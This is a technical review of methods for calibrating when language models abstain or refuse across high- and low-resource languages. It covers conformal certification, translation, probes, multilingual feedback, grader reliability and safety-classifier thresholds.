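| Answer rate, average of the other languages | 40.5% | 63.1% | 67.8% |
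| English lead, in points | 17.3 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
| Lowest answer rate | 9.8% (Javanese) | 29.4% (Burmese) | 39.6% (Khmer) |

Certification widened the gap between English and the other languages on two interfaces. With 500 labels, English led by 29 points on Decision-1 and 32 on pplx-decider, partly because certification failed more often in the other languages. On gpt-6-luna, the lead stayed at 18 points because the system now answered few requests even in English.

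### Borrowing data from related languages

A developer with few labels in one language might hope to use labels from related languages. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem and colleagues propose a method for groups that form a tree. For languages, the root could be the whole service, with language families below it and individual languages at the bottom.

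Each group in the tree gets its own threshold. The method computes an upper confidence limit on the selective error at each of 100 candidate thresholds and keeps the most permissive one whose limit is acceptable. Despite its name, this is closer to Learn-then-Test than to conformal risk control. The method divides the allowed chance of failure by the number of groups so that the guarantee holds for all of them at once. Adding 10 families and a root to the 51 languages makes 62 groups, which raises the minimum needed to certify a single threshold only from 122 error-free answers to 126.

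The system first tries the threshold for the request's own language. If that language has no certified threshold, or the request falls below it, the system tries the family's threshold and then the one for the whole service. The groups share data only through this fallback. A family's threshold applies to requests that the language thresholds left unanswered, which tend to be harder, so the method calibrates it on examples left over in the same way.

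Salem and colleagues give a proof that, with the chosen probability, all groups meet the limit at once if each level of the tree uses a separate part of the calibration data. In their experiments, they reused the same data at every level, which weakens the guarantee, though they estimate that the effect is usually small. The proof appears to have a gap because it does not correct for the search over 100 thresholds within each group. This may help explain why their version with one global threshold exceeded its limit in 9% to 11% of trials when the target was 5%, although noise in the test data would also contribute. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order would remove the need for a correction.

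#### What the tests covered

Salem and colleagues tested only in English, using three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They grouped the questions by difficulty and, in one set, by subject, and set the error limit at 10%. On the easier set, ARC Challenge, one global threshold let Qwen3-4B answer 85% of the questions with a selective error of 7.0%. With the tree, the model answered 48% with an error of 1.8% and never exceeded the limit in 500 trials. On the harder set, two of the models abstained on every question.

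Most of the improvement on ARC Challenge came from answering fewer questions. A single threshold set to match the tree's answer rate protected the worst group about as well as the tree did in five of six comparisons. A developer would not know that answer rate in advance, so the method still has some use for finding it.

Another of their experiments suggests that borrowed data helps only when labels are very scarce. They calibrated Llama-3.1-8B for ARC Challenge using labels from that set, either alone or combined with labels from the harder set. Adding the harder set's labels raised the answer rate from 28% to 34% when there were 50 ARC labels, but lowered it from 70% to 42% when there were 500.

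#### What language families would have to share

A family's threshold is still pooled, so its guarantee covers only the average over the family. For instance, a Bantu threshold could meet a 5% limit with an error rate of 3% on the 90% of its answers that are in Swahili and 20% on the 10% in Shona. The fallback also weakens the guarantee for a language with its own certificate, because the model answers some requests that miss the language's threshold but meet the family's.

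The family's certificate would protect each language only if answers with the same confidence were wrong about equally often in all of the family's languages. Protecting only the family average would still require the mix of languages in the traffic to match the mix in the calibration data. A model can treat related languages differently. Indonesian and Javanese are both Austronesian, but in the data from Yao and colleagues, gpt-6-luna was right on 76% of the Indonesian requests and 64% of the Javanese ones. At a threshold of 0.9, it answered 52% of requests in Indonesian and 27% in Javanese. Among the Dravidian languages, Decision-1 answered 56% of requests in Kannada and 33% in Tamil.

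A developer who needs a guarantee for each language would have to switch off the fallback and test each language separately, with no data shared between languages.

### Translated labels

Translating labelled English requests is often cheaper than labelling requests from native speakers, but a threshold certified on translations is guaranteed only for translations of that kind. All the non-English labels in the certification experiment came from professional translations of English commands to a voice assistant, so the certification rates apply to such commands. Users writing in Javanese may ask about other things, mix languages or use words that a translator would avoid. The interfaces were less confident on requests by native speakers of African languages than on the English translations.

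Small differences between translated and native requests can raise the error rate substantially. Suppose the system answers 40% of translated requests and gets 5% of those answers wrong, so the joint error is 2%. If native requests differ only in that another 5% of all requests get a wrong answer instead of a correct one, the joint error rises to 7% and the selective error rises from 5% to 17.5%, while the answer rate stays at 40%.

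Labels can also be wrong after translation. Random mistakes mostly make the system abstain more often, because they make correct answers look wrong. When Salem and colleagues changed 5% of the calibration labels at random, the answer rate for Qwen3-4B under a global threshold fell from 85% to 57%, and the selective error fell too. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because the certificate will be too optimistic if a model judges toxicity by the same English conventions as the copied labels.

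Translated labels are therefore more reasonable for requests such as setting an alarm, where the correct answer rarely varies from place to place, than for judgements of toxicity. They would also suit a service whose real inputs are translations, such as product descriptions localised from English.

Translated labels can also reduce the number of native labels a developer needs. The developer can use the translated labels to choose one threshold, then test only that threshold on native requests. Because the choice does not depend on the native labels, the test needs no correction for searching over thresholds. It passes with 45 native answers and no errors, or with 77 answers and at most one error. A threshold with an error rate well below 5% on the translations is most likely to pass. If the native requests are harder, the test will probably fail, and the system will abstain instead of relying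 on a false certificate.

A certificate also applies only to the model and prompt that produced the calibration data. When Salem and colleagues changed a prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20%, twice the 10% limit. Hosted models can change without any action by the developer. The name gpt-6-luna, for example, does not identify a fixed version. When Yao and colleagues sent the same requests on another day, the decision to answer or abstain at a threshold of 0.9 changed in 6% of cases.

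## Experiments that improve the confidence signal in low-resource languages

A well-chosen threshold can keep errors within a limit, but only a better confidence score lets the system answer more requests within that limit. Suppose a model is right on 700 of 1,000 Swahili requests, and a developer wants a selective error of 5%. With a poor score, the threshold that meets this target might let through 190 right answers and 10 wrong ones, an answer rate of 20%. With a score that better separates right answers from wrong ones, it might let through 570 right answers and 30 wrong ones, an answer rate of 60%.

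Averaging the probabilities from selected layers improved this separation in some models, but it required labels in each language. Other experiments translate the request into English, have the model reason in English, read the model's internal states, or compare its answers in several languages. Only the translation test by Yao and colleagues measured the answer rate at a fixed error rate.

### Translating requests into English

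Yao and colleagues used gpt-5.4-mini to translate the 50,000 non-English requests from their main MASSIVE test into English. They sent the translations to the same three interfaces, with the same English question and options. The table shows each result before and after translation.

| | gpt-6-luna | Decision-1 | pplx-decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average paired gap at 0.9, in points | 11.2 → 0.8 | 11.7 → 1.0 | 8.6 → 1.4 |
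| Answer rate at 0.9, Swahili | 36% → 58% | 41% → 72% | 48% → 76% |
| Lowest answer rate at 0.9 | 27% (Javanese) → 45% (Khmer) | 33% (Tamil) → 57% (Khmer) | 48% (Welsh) → 60% (Khmer) |
| Selective error at 0.9, Swahili | 5.8% → 7.1% | 5.2% → 4.8% | 4.0% → 6.1% |
| English lead at a 5% selective error, in points | 17.3 → 13.7 | 18.0 → 6.7 | 18.9 → 10.8 |

At a threshold of 0.9, translation nearly closed the paired gap. But when each language's threshold was fitted to a selective error of 5%, the answer rate in English was still 6.7 to 13.7 points above the average of the other languages. At that error target, translation raised the other languages' average answer rate by 11.3 points on Decision-1 and 8.1 points on pplx-decider. The 3.6-point increase on gpt-6-luna could be noise.

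The two measures disagree because the paired gap counts only requests the model gets right in both languages, while the fitted thresholds also depend on wrong answers. Out of 1,000 Swahili requests, gpt-6-luna answered 360 before translation and got about 21 wrong. After translation it answered 580 and got about 41 wrong, so the error rate on the additional 220 answers was about 9%. The same calculation gives about 10% for pplx-decider and 4% for Decision-1.

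Mistranslation is one possible reason for these errors. If the translator changes the meaning of a request, the model still receives a clear English sentence, and nothing in the input would lower its confidence. The increase in errors was not general, though, as the highest selective error in any language fell slightly on all three interfaces.

#### Whether translation only restored the original

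Because the MASSIVE requests are translations, translating them back into English might restore the originals. Apart from case and punctuation, 18.4% of the back-translations were identical to the original, ranging from 8.8% for Japanese to 35.2% for Afrikaans. Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison without these matches, and again with only the half of the back-translations least similar to the originals. In that half, the gap still fell from 11.5 to 0.9 points for gpt-6-luna, from 12.6 to 1.4 for Decision-1 and from 10.8 to 2.7 for pplx-decider.

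Their test on requests by native speakers of African languages is stronger evidence, because those requests were not translated from English. The table shows the effect of machine translation on 640 requests in each of Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu.

| | gpt-6-luna | Decision-1 | pplx-decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% → 89% | 70% → 92% | 81% → 91% |
| Answer rate at 0.9 | 60% → 78% | 43% → 81% | 66% → 85% |

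Translation therefore helps with real requests in low-resource languages, but it requires one more model call. These figures do not include the selective error, so they do not show how much the answer rate would rise at a fixed error limit.

The benefit of translation probably depends on the task. *MultiNRC* (2025), a set of reasoning questions in several languages, measured accuracy rather than confidence. Translating the questions into English helped with maths but made almost no difference on average for questions about culture. A model still has to know a local custom to answer a translated question about it. For toxicity, where the correct label can differ between places, translation could even hide the wording that the local judgement depends on.

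### Reasoning in English about a question in another language

A model can also reason in English without a separate translation step. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods of estimating uncertainty in 22 languages, including low-resource ones. The models wrote out their reasoning as they answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. Prompting them to reason in English about questions in low-resource languages substantially improved their uncertainty estimates and closed the gap in quality between low- and high-resource languages.

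Alfarano and colleagues conclude that models largely understand low-resource languages but are weak at generating text in them. Weak generation cannot explain the gaps on typed decision interfaces, where models write nothing in the user's language. For these models at least, poor understanding of the request must be part of the problem.

AUROC can rise with accuracy alone, so English reasoning might also help by making more answers correct. *PluraMath* (2026), a test of mathematical reasoning in high-resource and underrepresented languages, found that a prompt to reason in English raised accuracy for some models and languages. Part of that gain may have come from the instruction to reason step by step, which the ordinary prompt lacked. A fairer comparison would ask for step-by-step reasoning in both languages. Translating the problems into a high-resource language helped one model marginally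 and the others not at all, so the large effect of translation on the typed interfaces may not extend to harder tasks.

Alfarano and colleagues got the best results for smaller models from the probabilities the model assigns to its own text. For larger models, asking the model to state its confidence worked better, and this can also be done with hosted models that do not expose their probabilities. Asking for stated confidence loses much of the speed of a typed interface, because written reasoning takes more computation than a single pass over a list of options.

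### Reading confidence from internal states

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tested whether a confidence score trained in one language works in others without any new labels. Their score is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the vectors of numbers inside the model (its hidden states) and predicts whether the answer is correct. It first takes a weighted average of the hidden states from all L layers,

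h = α₁h₁ + … + α_L h_L,

and then computes the confidence as σ(v·h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the layer weights α, the vector v and the number b. The language model itself does not change.

They trained the probe on French and applied it to five other languages. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, wrote short answers to questions from MKQA, which people originally typed into a search engine, and from Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3 when the probe's input is the hidden states at the last token of the answer. The number in brackets is the AUROC of a probe trained on the test language instead of French.

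| Test language | MKQA | Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.82 (0.83) | 0.74 (0.77) |
| English | 0.70 (0.78) | 0.72 (0.76) |
| Polish | 0.73 (0.82) | 0.75 (0.79) |
| Russian | 0.80 (0.79) | 0.72 (0.80) |
| Japanese | 0.64 (0.87) | 0.72 (0.79) |

The probe transferred almost without loss to Spanish, which is closely related to French, and worst to Japanese on MKQA. Kyriakou and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the other languages, and those transferred best between related languages with the same script. GPT-4.1 models judged which answers were correct, and they agreed less with native speakers in Japanese than in the other languages. But noisy labels are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop in Japanese, because a probe trained on Japanese reached 0.87 with labels from the same judges.

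For abstention, the probe does not clearly improve on a much simpler score, the average probability of the answer's tokens. On MKQA, the simpler score had an AUROC of 0.81 in Spanish, 0.79 in Russian and 0.81 in Japanese, compared with 0.82, 0.80 and 0.64 for the French probe. On Global-MMLU, the probe was better in Spanish (0.74 against 0.70) but slightly worse in Russian and Japanese. The probe had a more consistent advantage in expected calibration error, which was 16% to 42% in these three languages, compared with 56% to 62% for the token probabilities. A developer who fits a threshold on labels in the target language gains little from the lower calibration error, because the threshold adapts to the scale of the score.

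A developer who keeps a French threshold for other languages relies on the scale of the confidence scores, which did not transfer reliably. On Global-MMLU, the probe's ECE rose from 16% in French to 42% in Russian. Only 22% of the model's Russian answers were correct, so at least part of this error was overconfidence, and a French threshold would probably let through too many wrong answers. The ECE depended more on how similar the model's accuracy was in two languages than on how closely the languages were related.

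The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the hidden states. However, it requires access to those states, which hosted models usually do not provide. Kyriakou and colleagues tested none of the lowest-resource languages and expect weaker transfer there. The poor result in Japanese supports that expectation, because Japanese has far more text available than Javanese or Khmer.

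### Asking for feedback in related languages

Earlier work tried to improve abstention by having the model review its own answer. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) showed that existing methods worked less well in low-resource languages. Its measure, abstain accuracy, is the share of questions on which the system answers correctly or abstains when its answer would have been wrong.

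The study compared eight high-resource languages with seven low-resource ones from South Asia: Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada. With Aya-13B, an open multilingual model, abstain accuracy dropped by up to 20.5 points, from 61.5% to 41.0% for one prompting method. With GPT-4, the abstain accuracy of another method dropped by 32 to 33 points on each of two datasets. One failure occurred because Aya, when asked for its confidence in a low-resource language, gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question, which makes a threshold useless.

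Their own method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It writes a paragraph of feedback on that answer in each of three languages related to the language of the question.
3. It reads the feedback and judges whether the answer is true or false. If it judges the answer false, the system abstains.

The related languages are those closest to the question's language in features such as grammar, sound and geography. The idea is that feedback in different languages draws on different parts of the model's knowledge. The decisions were most accurate when the pieces of feedback disagreed, which happened more often with related languages than with languages chosen in other ways.

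The method had the highest average abstain accuracy in low-resource languages for all four combinations of model and dataset in the main results. The largest gain was with GPT-4 on exam questions, where abstain accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 62.1% for the best earlier method. This is a gain of 5.7 points, or 9.2% in relative terms. Feedback in three random languages reached 63.1%. When Aya generated the feedback on GPT-4's answers, accuracy was 71.5%, so a weaker model that covers more languages can give useful feedback.

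Abstain accuracy is a poor measure of selective error, because it also rewards abstentions. If a model is right on 30% of questions, a system that never answers has an abstain accuracy of 70%. These gains cannot show whether the answers users received were more reliable.

Feng and colleagues also compared abstentions on the same questions in different languages. Among three high-resource languages, 70.5% of abstentions occurred in at least two of the languages, compared with only 48.4% among three low-resource languages. A system that uses the English version of a question to decide whether to abstain would therefore often decide differently from one that uses the Telugu version.

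#### Deciding when to ignore the feedback

Feedback can itself be wrong and talk the model out of a correct answer. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, try to detect when it is worth using. The model first judges its answer three times without feedback, and then three times with feedback in each of three related languages. The method compares two quantities:

- the direct effect, which is how far the verdicts without feedback are from a coin toss
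- the effect of the feedback, which is how far the verdicts with feedback in a given language are from those without it.

If the direct effect is at least as large as the feedback effect in every language, the final decision is the majority of the verdicts without feedback. Otherwise, it is the majority of the nine verdicts with feedback.

The low-resource languages in this test were Bengali, Telugu, Nepali and Kannada, each with less than 0.1% of the pretraining data. In these languages, CausalAbstain matched the abstain accuracy of Feng and colleagues' method in one of six combinations of model and dataset, and was 2.4 to 8.4 points higher in the other five. With ChatGPT, however, prompting the model for its confidence scored higher than both methods, at 59.6% and 60.3% on the two datasets, compared with 55.5% and 53.4% for CausalAbstain.

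The causal comparison seems to contribute little. When Sun and colleagues skipped it and always used the vote with feedback, average abstain accuracy across all eight languages fell by only 0.6 to 2.3 points. The full method also takes more model calls. They count 10 per question, compared with 5 for the earlier feedback method, and their count appears to leave out the repeated verdicts without feedback. A version with feedback only in the question's own language takes 4 calls by the same count.

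### Agreement between answers in several languages

*MKA* (Duwal, 2025) uses agreement between languages as the confidence score. A translation model translates the question and its options into six other languages, the language model answers each version, and the translation model translates the answers back into the original language. The method picks the answer most similar to the others. Its confidence is the average similarity between that answer and the rest, with extra weight for close matches, and it abstains when the confidence is below a cutoff.

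The test used 200 exam questions in each of six languages. The table compares the best result for each language with the best result of a model that answers every question directly. The score is the share of correct decisions (right answers plus justified abstentions) multiplied by the answer rate.

| Language | Direct answers | With MKA | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 24.5% | 42.0% | +71.2% |
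| Indonesian | 43.5% | 52.8% | +21.4% |
| Swahili | 28.5% | 34.2% | +20.1% |
| English | 62.0% | 71.6% | +15.5% |
| Japanese | 51.5% | 45.5% | −11.6% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 29.4% | −24.6% |

The gain of 71.2% in Bengali exaggerates the benefit. The direct answers were a weak baseline, since several models scored far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because of how they phrased their answers. The score also rises when a system abstains at random. A system with an accuracy of 24.5% would score about 28% if it abstained on a random quarter of the questions. And Duwal chose each model's cutoff using the same runs that produced the results.

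The fall in Yoruba could also occur in other low-resource languages. Duwal suggests poor translation as the cause, because the translation model scored much lower on standard tests for Yoruba than for Swahili. Agreement between answers is a useful signal only if disagreement comes from the model's uncertainty rather than from differences between the translations. The method also takes six model calls and a dozen translations per request, while simply translating the request into English takes one of each.

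### Setting a threshold on the new score

None of these methods limits the error rate by itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) makes this point about uncertainty scores in general and adds a calibration step based on confidence intervals. A developer could also use the tests described earlier for certifying selective error, which work with any score fixed before the developer looks at the calibration labels.

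The calibration requests must go through the same steps as later requests, including the same translator, prompt and model. If the original requests are exchangeable, applying the same steps to each one keeps them exchangeable, and the usual proofs hold. Each label should be the correct answer to the original request, not to its translation. A mistranslation that leads to a wrong answer then counts as an error, so the guarantee covers translation errors as well as model errors.

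A confidence threshold fitted on other data may not suit translated requests. Translation changes the model's confidence, so a threshold fitted on the untranslated requests would no longer fit. A threshold fitted on the English originals makes no allowance for translation errors. At a threshold of 0.9, gpt-6-luna's selective error was 5.1% on the English originals and 7.1% on the translated Swahili requests. Even small differences in processing can matter, such as the number of requests translated per call. Yao and colleagues translated 50 at a time, while a live service would usually translate them one at a time.

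Translation could reduce the number of labels needed for certification. For gpt-6-luna in Javanese, it raised the answer rate at 0.9 from 27% to 57%, so the smallest sample that could pass would fall from about 167 labels to about 79.

Translating Swahili requests into English might also make weighted conformal prediction usable between languages, because the translated requests overlap with English ones. The method would still require an English sentence to have the same correct answer whether it is an original or a translation, and mistranslations break that requirement. No one appears to have tested this combination.

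The developer needs separate labels for training the probe and for calibration. A developer who trains the probe on French can use all of the Swahili labels for calibration, which helps when there are only a hundred or so.

The two feedback methods return a decision to answer or abstain instead of a score. A developer can still certify that decision with a single test, but if the test fails, there is no stricter threshold to try. With CausalAbstain, however, the share of the nine verdicts that are "true" is a rough score with ten levels. The developer could first test a rule under which the model answers only when all nine verdicts are "true", and then relax the rule one level at a time.

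## Free-text answers and refusals of disallowed requests

With a typed decision interface, the model chooses from a fixed list, so a developer can score every option and compare the model's choice with one correct label. When an assistant writes its own answers instead, many wordings can be correct, the model may never produce any of them, and a person or a program has to judge whether each answer is correct. All three differences can make a threshold set in English less reliable in another language.

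### When no sampled answer is correct

Split conformal prediction computes a score for every possible answer, which is impossible when the answer can be any text. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the prediction set by sampling instead. It repeatedly draws answers from the model and discards any that are too similar to an earlier one or whose estimated quality is too low. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set reaches a threshold. Learn-then-Test chooses the thresholds for similarity, quality and confidence, which gives a high-probability bound on how often the set contains no acceptable answer.

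This works only if the model produces an acceptable answer within a limited number of samples. Quach and colleagues allow at most 20. Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues found in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) that GPT-4o-mini solved about 85% of the problems in MATH, a maths benchmark, within 25 attempts. Out of 1,000 problems, about 150 would have no correct answer among the 25, while a 90% guarantee allows only 100 misses. The system must therefore abstain on at least 50 problems, and on more if it cannot identify the unsolved ones. In their test, the procedure of Quach and colleagues abstained on every problem until the permitted miss rate reached 20%, and on some problems until it reached 25%.

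Shahrokhi and colleagues instead predict how many samples each request needs, and abstain only on requests that need more than the budget allows. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of samples needed to find a correct answer with probability 1 − α is

ln α / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

Since p is only an estimate, they correct the prediction with a conformal step on calibration data.

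The formula also shows how a change of language could affect the guarantee. Suppose a model's samples are correct 20% of the time on every English request and 5% of the time on every Swahili request. With α = 0.1, English needs 11 samples and Swahili needs 45. If a developer uses 11 samples for Swahili too, the set contains a correct answer for 91% of English requests but only 43% of Swahili ones. With 25 samples, the Swahili figure would rise to only 72%. No threshold can fix this, because the missing answers were never sampled. Quach and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover a change in distribution between calibration and use.

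### Agreement between sampled answers

This limit does not apply in the same form to a system that gives a single answer or abstains. Such a system needs a score only for the answer it would give, and it can abstain when the model produces no good answer. A weak model then lowers the answer rate instead of making the guarantee unattainable.

The 2024 method of Yadkori and colleagues uses agreement between sampled answers as its score. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) restates the method as a rule that the system abstains when the score is below a threshold λ, chosen by conformal risk control to keep the rate of hallucinated answers below α. This limits the joint error but not the selective error.

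The method needs another threshold, β, to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. An answer matches the reference if a similarity function scores the pair at β or higher. Yadkori and colleagues set β with a separate conformal procedure, whereas *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* proposes setting λ and β together on one calibration set. In either case, a β chosen on English pairs may be too strict or too loose in Swahili, where the similarity function may behave differently.

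### A bound on selective error from semantic entropy

Dong and Shinnou also sample several answers, but they promise a high-probability bound on selective error. Their main score is semantic entropy. The model answers each question ten times, and the method groups answers that mean the same. In its simplest form, with pⱼ as the share of answers in group j, the score is

−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

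It is 0 when all ten answers agree, and 0.50 when they split eight to two.

The comparison of meanings can change this score even when the model's knowledge stays the same. Suppose the model names Germany in all ten answers to a Swahili question, writing "Ujerumani" in six and "Germany" in four. If the comparison treats these as different countries, the entropy is 0.67, and the unanimous Swahili answer looks less certain than the English answer, where two of the ten samples disagreed. The system would then abstain too often. If the comparison instead merges answers that differ, the score is too low and the system gives wrong answers that it should have withheld. Even a perfect comparison cannot detect a mistake that the model repeats in all ten answers.

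Like Salem and colleagues, Dong and Shinnou keep the most permissive threshold whose upper confidence limit on the selective error is at most α. The choice of limit matters. With 4 errors in 200 answers, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) limit at 90% confidence is about 4%, while the simpler Hoeffding limit is 9.6%.

They tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions, and TriviaQA, which requires short written answers. The table gives the TriviaQA results with the exact limit, from 100 random splits of the data into equal calibration and test halves. The answer rates are averages over only the splits in which some threshold passed.

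| Model | Error rate without abstention | Splits with a threshold, 5% target | Answer rate, 5% target | Answer rate, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 1 | 30% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 66 | 24% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 96 | 39% | 83% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 100 | 67% | 93% |
| Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 100 | 57% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 100 | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 100 | 62% | 99.9% |

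At the 5% target, the average selective error was between 3.7% and 4.2% for every model except Vicuna-7B, which had 5.7% in its single successful split. With the Hoeffding limit, only LLaMA-3.1-8B obtained a threshold, in 48 splits. The 5% target was hardest to meet for the less accurate models, so a model that is less accurate in Swahili than in English would probably also certify fewer answers in Swahili.

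These averages are limited evidence for the promise because Dong and Shinnou report the mean and spread of the error, but not how often it exceeded 5%. Their experiments also omit a correction that the theorem requires, a stricter test at each of K thresholds fixed in advance. They justify the omission by saying they use fixed-sequence testing, but that method requires stopping at the first failure, and the published algorithm continues past it. A developer who wants the full guarantee should use the version in the theorem.

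### Confidence corrected by the model's internal geometry

Xu and colleagues first choose a desired answer rate. They then compute an uncertainty score for each calibration question and set the threshold at the rank that gives this rate. With 99 questions and a rate of 60%, the threshold is the 60th smallest score, and a new question has a 60% chance of being answered. Setting the threshold does not require knowing the correct answers. Labels are used only afterwards, for the bound on selective error described earlier.

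The method starts with perplexity, which is low when the model gave each token of its answer a high probability, and corrects it using measurements of how the model's internal vectors change from layer to layer. Each layer updates the vector with a component called the MLP, which researchers associate with stored facts. The method measures how much the MLP contributes, how far the vector turns, and how closely it aligns with the average vectors for earlier correct and incorrect answers. The idea is that an answer is more reliable if stored knowledge visibly changed the model's prediction. A small trained model then combines these measurements with the language model's original confidence in each token.

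The tests covered six English datasets, including open questions, science questions and school maths. With Gemma-3-4B, the new score had a higher AUROC than all eight alternatives on every dataset. The lead over the best alternative was 0.16 on TruthfulQA (0.86 against 0.70) but only 0.01 on CommonsenseQA (0.72 against 0.71). On average, 75.0% of the answers given under conformal abstention were correct, the highest share among the methods compared.

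Using the method in Swahili would take many labels, because Xu and colleagues use 80% of each dataset to build the score and only 10% to set the threshold. A developer could build the score on English data instead, but it would then measure how typical an answer is of correct English answers. The model's internal vectors for Swahili may differ from those even when the answer is right.

Fixing the answer rate can also force a model to give wrong answers in its weaker languages. A developer could require a 60% answer rate in each language to make the service look equal. If the model is right on 80% of English questions, a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would make every English answer it gives correct. If it is right on only 30% of Swahili questions, at least half of the Swahili answers it gives must be wrong, however good the score is. A limit on selective error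 would instead make the system abstain on more Swahili questions.

### Long answers

A long answer can be partly right, so some methods remove doubtful claims instead of withholding the whole text. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, split each answer into factual claims and delete those whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every remaining claim is correct.

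An empty answer satisfies this condition, so the guarantee resembles a limit on joint error. With α = 10%, suppose the filter deletes every claim from 60% of Swahili answers. Up to a quarter of the remaining answers could then contain a false claim.

Rubashevskii and colleagues found that one threshold calibrated on texts about inventions and landmarks met the target on average but was too strict for inventions and too lenient for landmarks. Languages could differ in the same way. To correct this, they predict how strict the threshold should be from an embedding of the prompt, then calibrate the rescaled scores. This kept the average guarantee and made coverage more even between the two topics. Applying the method to languages would require labelled training answers in each language and an embedding that retains the language of the prompt.

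### Guarantees about the grader's verdicts

All of these methods require calibration answers labeled as correct or incorrect. Checking thousands of free-text answers by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers usually automate it. Dong and Shinnou count a TriviaQA answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference passes a cutoff of 0.6. For X-ray reports, Quach and colleagues check whether a second model assigns the same 14 labels to the generated report and the radiologist's. Rubashevskii and colleagues use GPT-4o to label claims. The resulting guarantee applies to correctness as judged by these automatic labels, and it extends to actual correctness only as far as the labels are right.

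Suppose a grader accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones, and the developer limits the graded selective error to 5%. At that limit, the grader marks 50 of 1,000 answers as wrong. Those are 90% of the wrong answers, so the true number is about 56 and the true selective error is 5.6%, slightly above the limit. If the grader accepted half of the wrong answers in Swahili, a graded error of 5% in that language would mean a true error of 10%.

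The damage can be much greater if the grader accepts the same mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. Suppose the model gets 300 of 1,000 Swahili questions wrong, and the grader again accepts 10% of these wrong answers, or 30. The system answers 400 questions, and the grader marks 20 of the answers as wrong, which is exactly 5%. If all 30 wrongly accepted answers are among the 400, there are actually 50 errors, and the true selective error is 12.5%. This could happen if the grader and the model learned the same misconception from similar text, or if both misread the same Swahili word.

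Rejecting right answers is safer than accepting wrong ones, but it can make the system useless. If a grader rejects 10% of right answers regardless of the model's confidence, the graded error is at least 10% even for a perfect model, so probably no threshold will meet a 5% target. Exact matching against one reference answer could have this effect in a language where names and nouns take many forms. Quach and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds when the grader is too strict, as long as it never accepts an unacceptable answer.

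By contrast, the grader that Xu and colleagues use leans toward marking answers correct. One model rewrites the answer and the reference as full statements, and another scores how well they agree. Answers that score above 0.8 count as correct. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 then review the rest, and an answer also counts as correct if both approve it. The review recovers correct answers with unusual wording, but no model rechecks the answers that passed the first stage, so wrong answers accepted there still count as correct.

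Kyriakou and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 graders agreed less with native speakers in Japanese, which is some evidence that graders are less reliable in certain languages. The problem may be worse in low-resource languages, though newer graders may be better. How much this would distort an abstention guarantee is unknown, because agreement over all answers does not measure how many confident wrong answers a grader accepts. The tests by Xu and colleagues and by Dong and Shinnou both used English data, so they do not help answer this question.

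A developer can limit the problem without having people grade everything by using the automatic grader to help choose a threshold, then having native speakers check the system's answers to new requests at that threshold, as in the earlier test of a threshold chosen on translated labels. The grader's mistakes can then make the test more likely to fail, but they cannot make the certificate false.

### Refusing disallowed requests

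A model abstains when its confidence in an answer is low, but it should refuse a disallowed request even when its confidence is high. A confidence threshold therefore gives no protection against such requests. Many systems use a separate safety classifier to score how likely each request is to be disallowed, and they refuse when the score reaches a threshold.

The system can err by refusing a harmless request or by answering a disallowed one. Raising the threshold reduces refusals of harmless requests but lets more disallowed requests through. A single overall error rate would hide this tradeoff. If 1% of requests are disallowed, a system that never refuses is wrong only 1% of the time.

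Conformal calibration can control either error using examples of only one type. Suppose a developer has 99 disallowed English requests and wants the system to answer at most 5% of such requests. The threshold is the fifth smallest of their 99 scores. By the usual ranking argument, the system then answers a new disallowed request with probability 5%. *FactTest*, by Nie, Hou and colleagues, similarly controls the probability that a hallucination passes as truthful, with a guarantee that holds for finite samples and any distribution. For refusals, a disallowed request takes the place of the hallucination.

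The threshold would fail in Swahili for the same reason an abstention threshold would. If the classifier recognises disallowed content less well in Swahili, more disallowed requests will score too low. If 30% of them scored below the English threshold, the system would answer 300 of every 1,000 disallowed Swahili requests instead of 50. If the classifier treats unfamiliar text as suspicious, harmless requests will score too high, and Swahili speakers will get more refusals for ordinary questions. Both errors can rise together when the classifier separates disallowed requests from harmless ones less clearly. Unlabelled requests are not enough to detect this, because a higher refusal rate could also mean that more of the requests were disallowed.

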